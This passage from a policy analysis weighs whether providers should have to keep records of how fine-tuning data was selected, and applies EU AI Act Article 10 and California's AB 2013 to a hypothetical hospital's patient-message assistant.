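Small companies may still struggle, because a firm with five employees may have no one who can set that program up. The EU accepted in the Omnibus that compliance was more burdensome than expected, and it extended some of the relief for small businesses to somewhat larger ones. According to the law firm Abreu Advogados, the benefits include a simplified form for technical documentation and capped fines. Regulators could similarly publish a free template and a tool that fills it in. They should be wary of exempting small firms entirely, since a small firm can fine-tune a model that thousands of patients use.

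Keeping the records themselves raises a stronger privacy objection than keeping a manifest. A law that made the hospital store 190,000 rejected patient messages for years would create a new risk for the people it was meant to protect. A legal duty should therefore cover identifiers, scores and group totals rather than the full text.

Trade secrets matter mainly if the records have to be public. A competitor could learn a lot from a company's selection target, perhaps enough to copy months of work. A regulator bound by confidentiality could read the same records with far less risk, and technical proofs might let it check some claims without seeing the data. The public could get a shorter statement disclosing that a program selected the data, what kind of examples guided it, and who approved those examples.

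The objection that companies would comply only in form is harder to answer. Blankvoort and colleagues designed their checks for two kinds of provider, one that makes a genuine effort and one that leaves fields empty or fills them with vague text. An empty field is fairly easy to spot, but it is much harder to notice that a fully accurate manifest describes a selection guided by 60 bad replies. A duty to keep records therefore needs an inspector who sometimes reads the validation set, but not all of Europe's national authorities were ready by the original deadline.

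Laws also risk being tied to today's methods. A rule that required reference checkpoints would make no sense for a selector that uses a language model to rate each record. It would be better to require whatever another team would need to repeat the selection, and leave the details to standards that are easier to update.

On balance, there is a strong case for requiring records for high-risk systems, where poor data selection can injure people and providers already have to document their data. There is little reason to require them of every hobbyist who fine-tunes a chatbot, and even less to make full records public, because inspectors can do most of the checking in private.

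### What the hospital would have to do

In Europe, the hospital's duties would depend on what its assistant does. The hospital would be the provider, because it develops the assistant and puts it into service for its own use.

| Use of the assistant | Likely status | Article 10 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts routine replies that staff check | Not high-risk | Does not apply |
| Sorts emergency patients by urgency | High-risk under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
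| Recommends treatment, as a medical device that needs outside approval | High-risk under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The last row may change because the Omnibus allows the Commission to limit some duties, including those in Article 10, where existing product law protects people equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases, so the hospital cannot yet be sure which data rules a medical version would have to follow.

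If Article 10 did apply, the specimen records would meet much of it. They show where the messages came from, that patients consented to their use in choosing training data, and which groups are missing. But Article 10 also requires the hospital to identify how it could address gaps, such as the lack of second-language messages about medication, and the "known gaps" field only lists them. Nurse A wrote model replies for both the validation and test sets, which makes it harder to call the final test independent. Someone else should rewrite the test replies before the hospital relies on the results.

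The hospital would not have to publish a European training summary, because its fine-tuning uses far too little computing. California's AB 2013 covers systems for the public but excludes those for a hospital's medical staff. If only doctors used the assistant, to draft replies, the hospital would probably have nothing to publish. If patients could chat with it directly, the hospital would have to post a summary listing the sources or owners of its datasets, which would probably mean naming its eight suppliers. The hospital should check that the suppliers' contracts allow this before signing them.

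Suppose the hospital puts a treatment-recommending version into service in 2027, then rewrites ten of the 60 replies in 2029 and retrains it. For a private hospital, whether Article 10 applies at all could depend on whether this counts as a significant change in design. The number of edited replies would be a poor guide, since a small edit can replace many training records or hardly any. The hospital could compare the old and new manifests to see how much of the subset had changed, but only if it had kept the 2027 manifest, which the law did not yet require.
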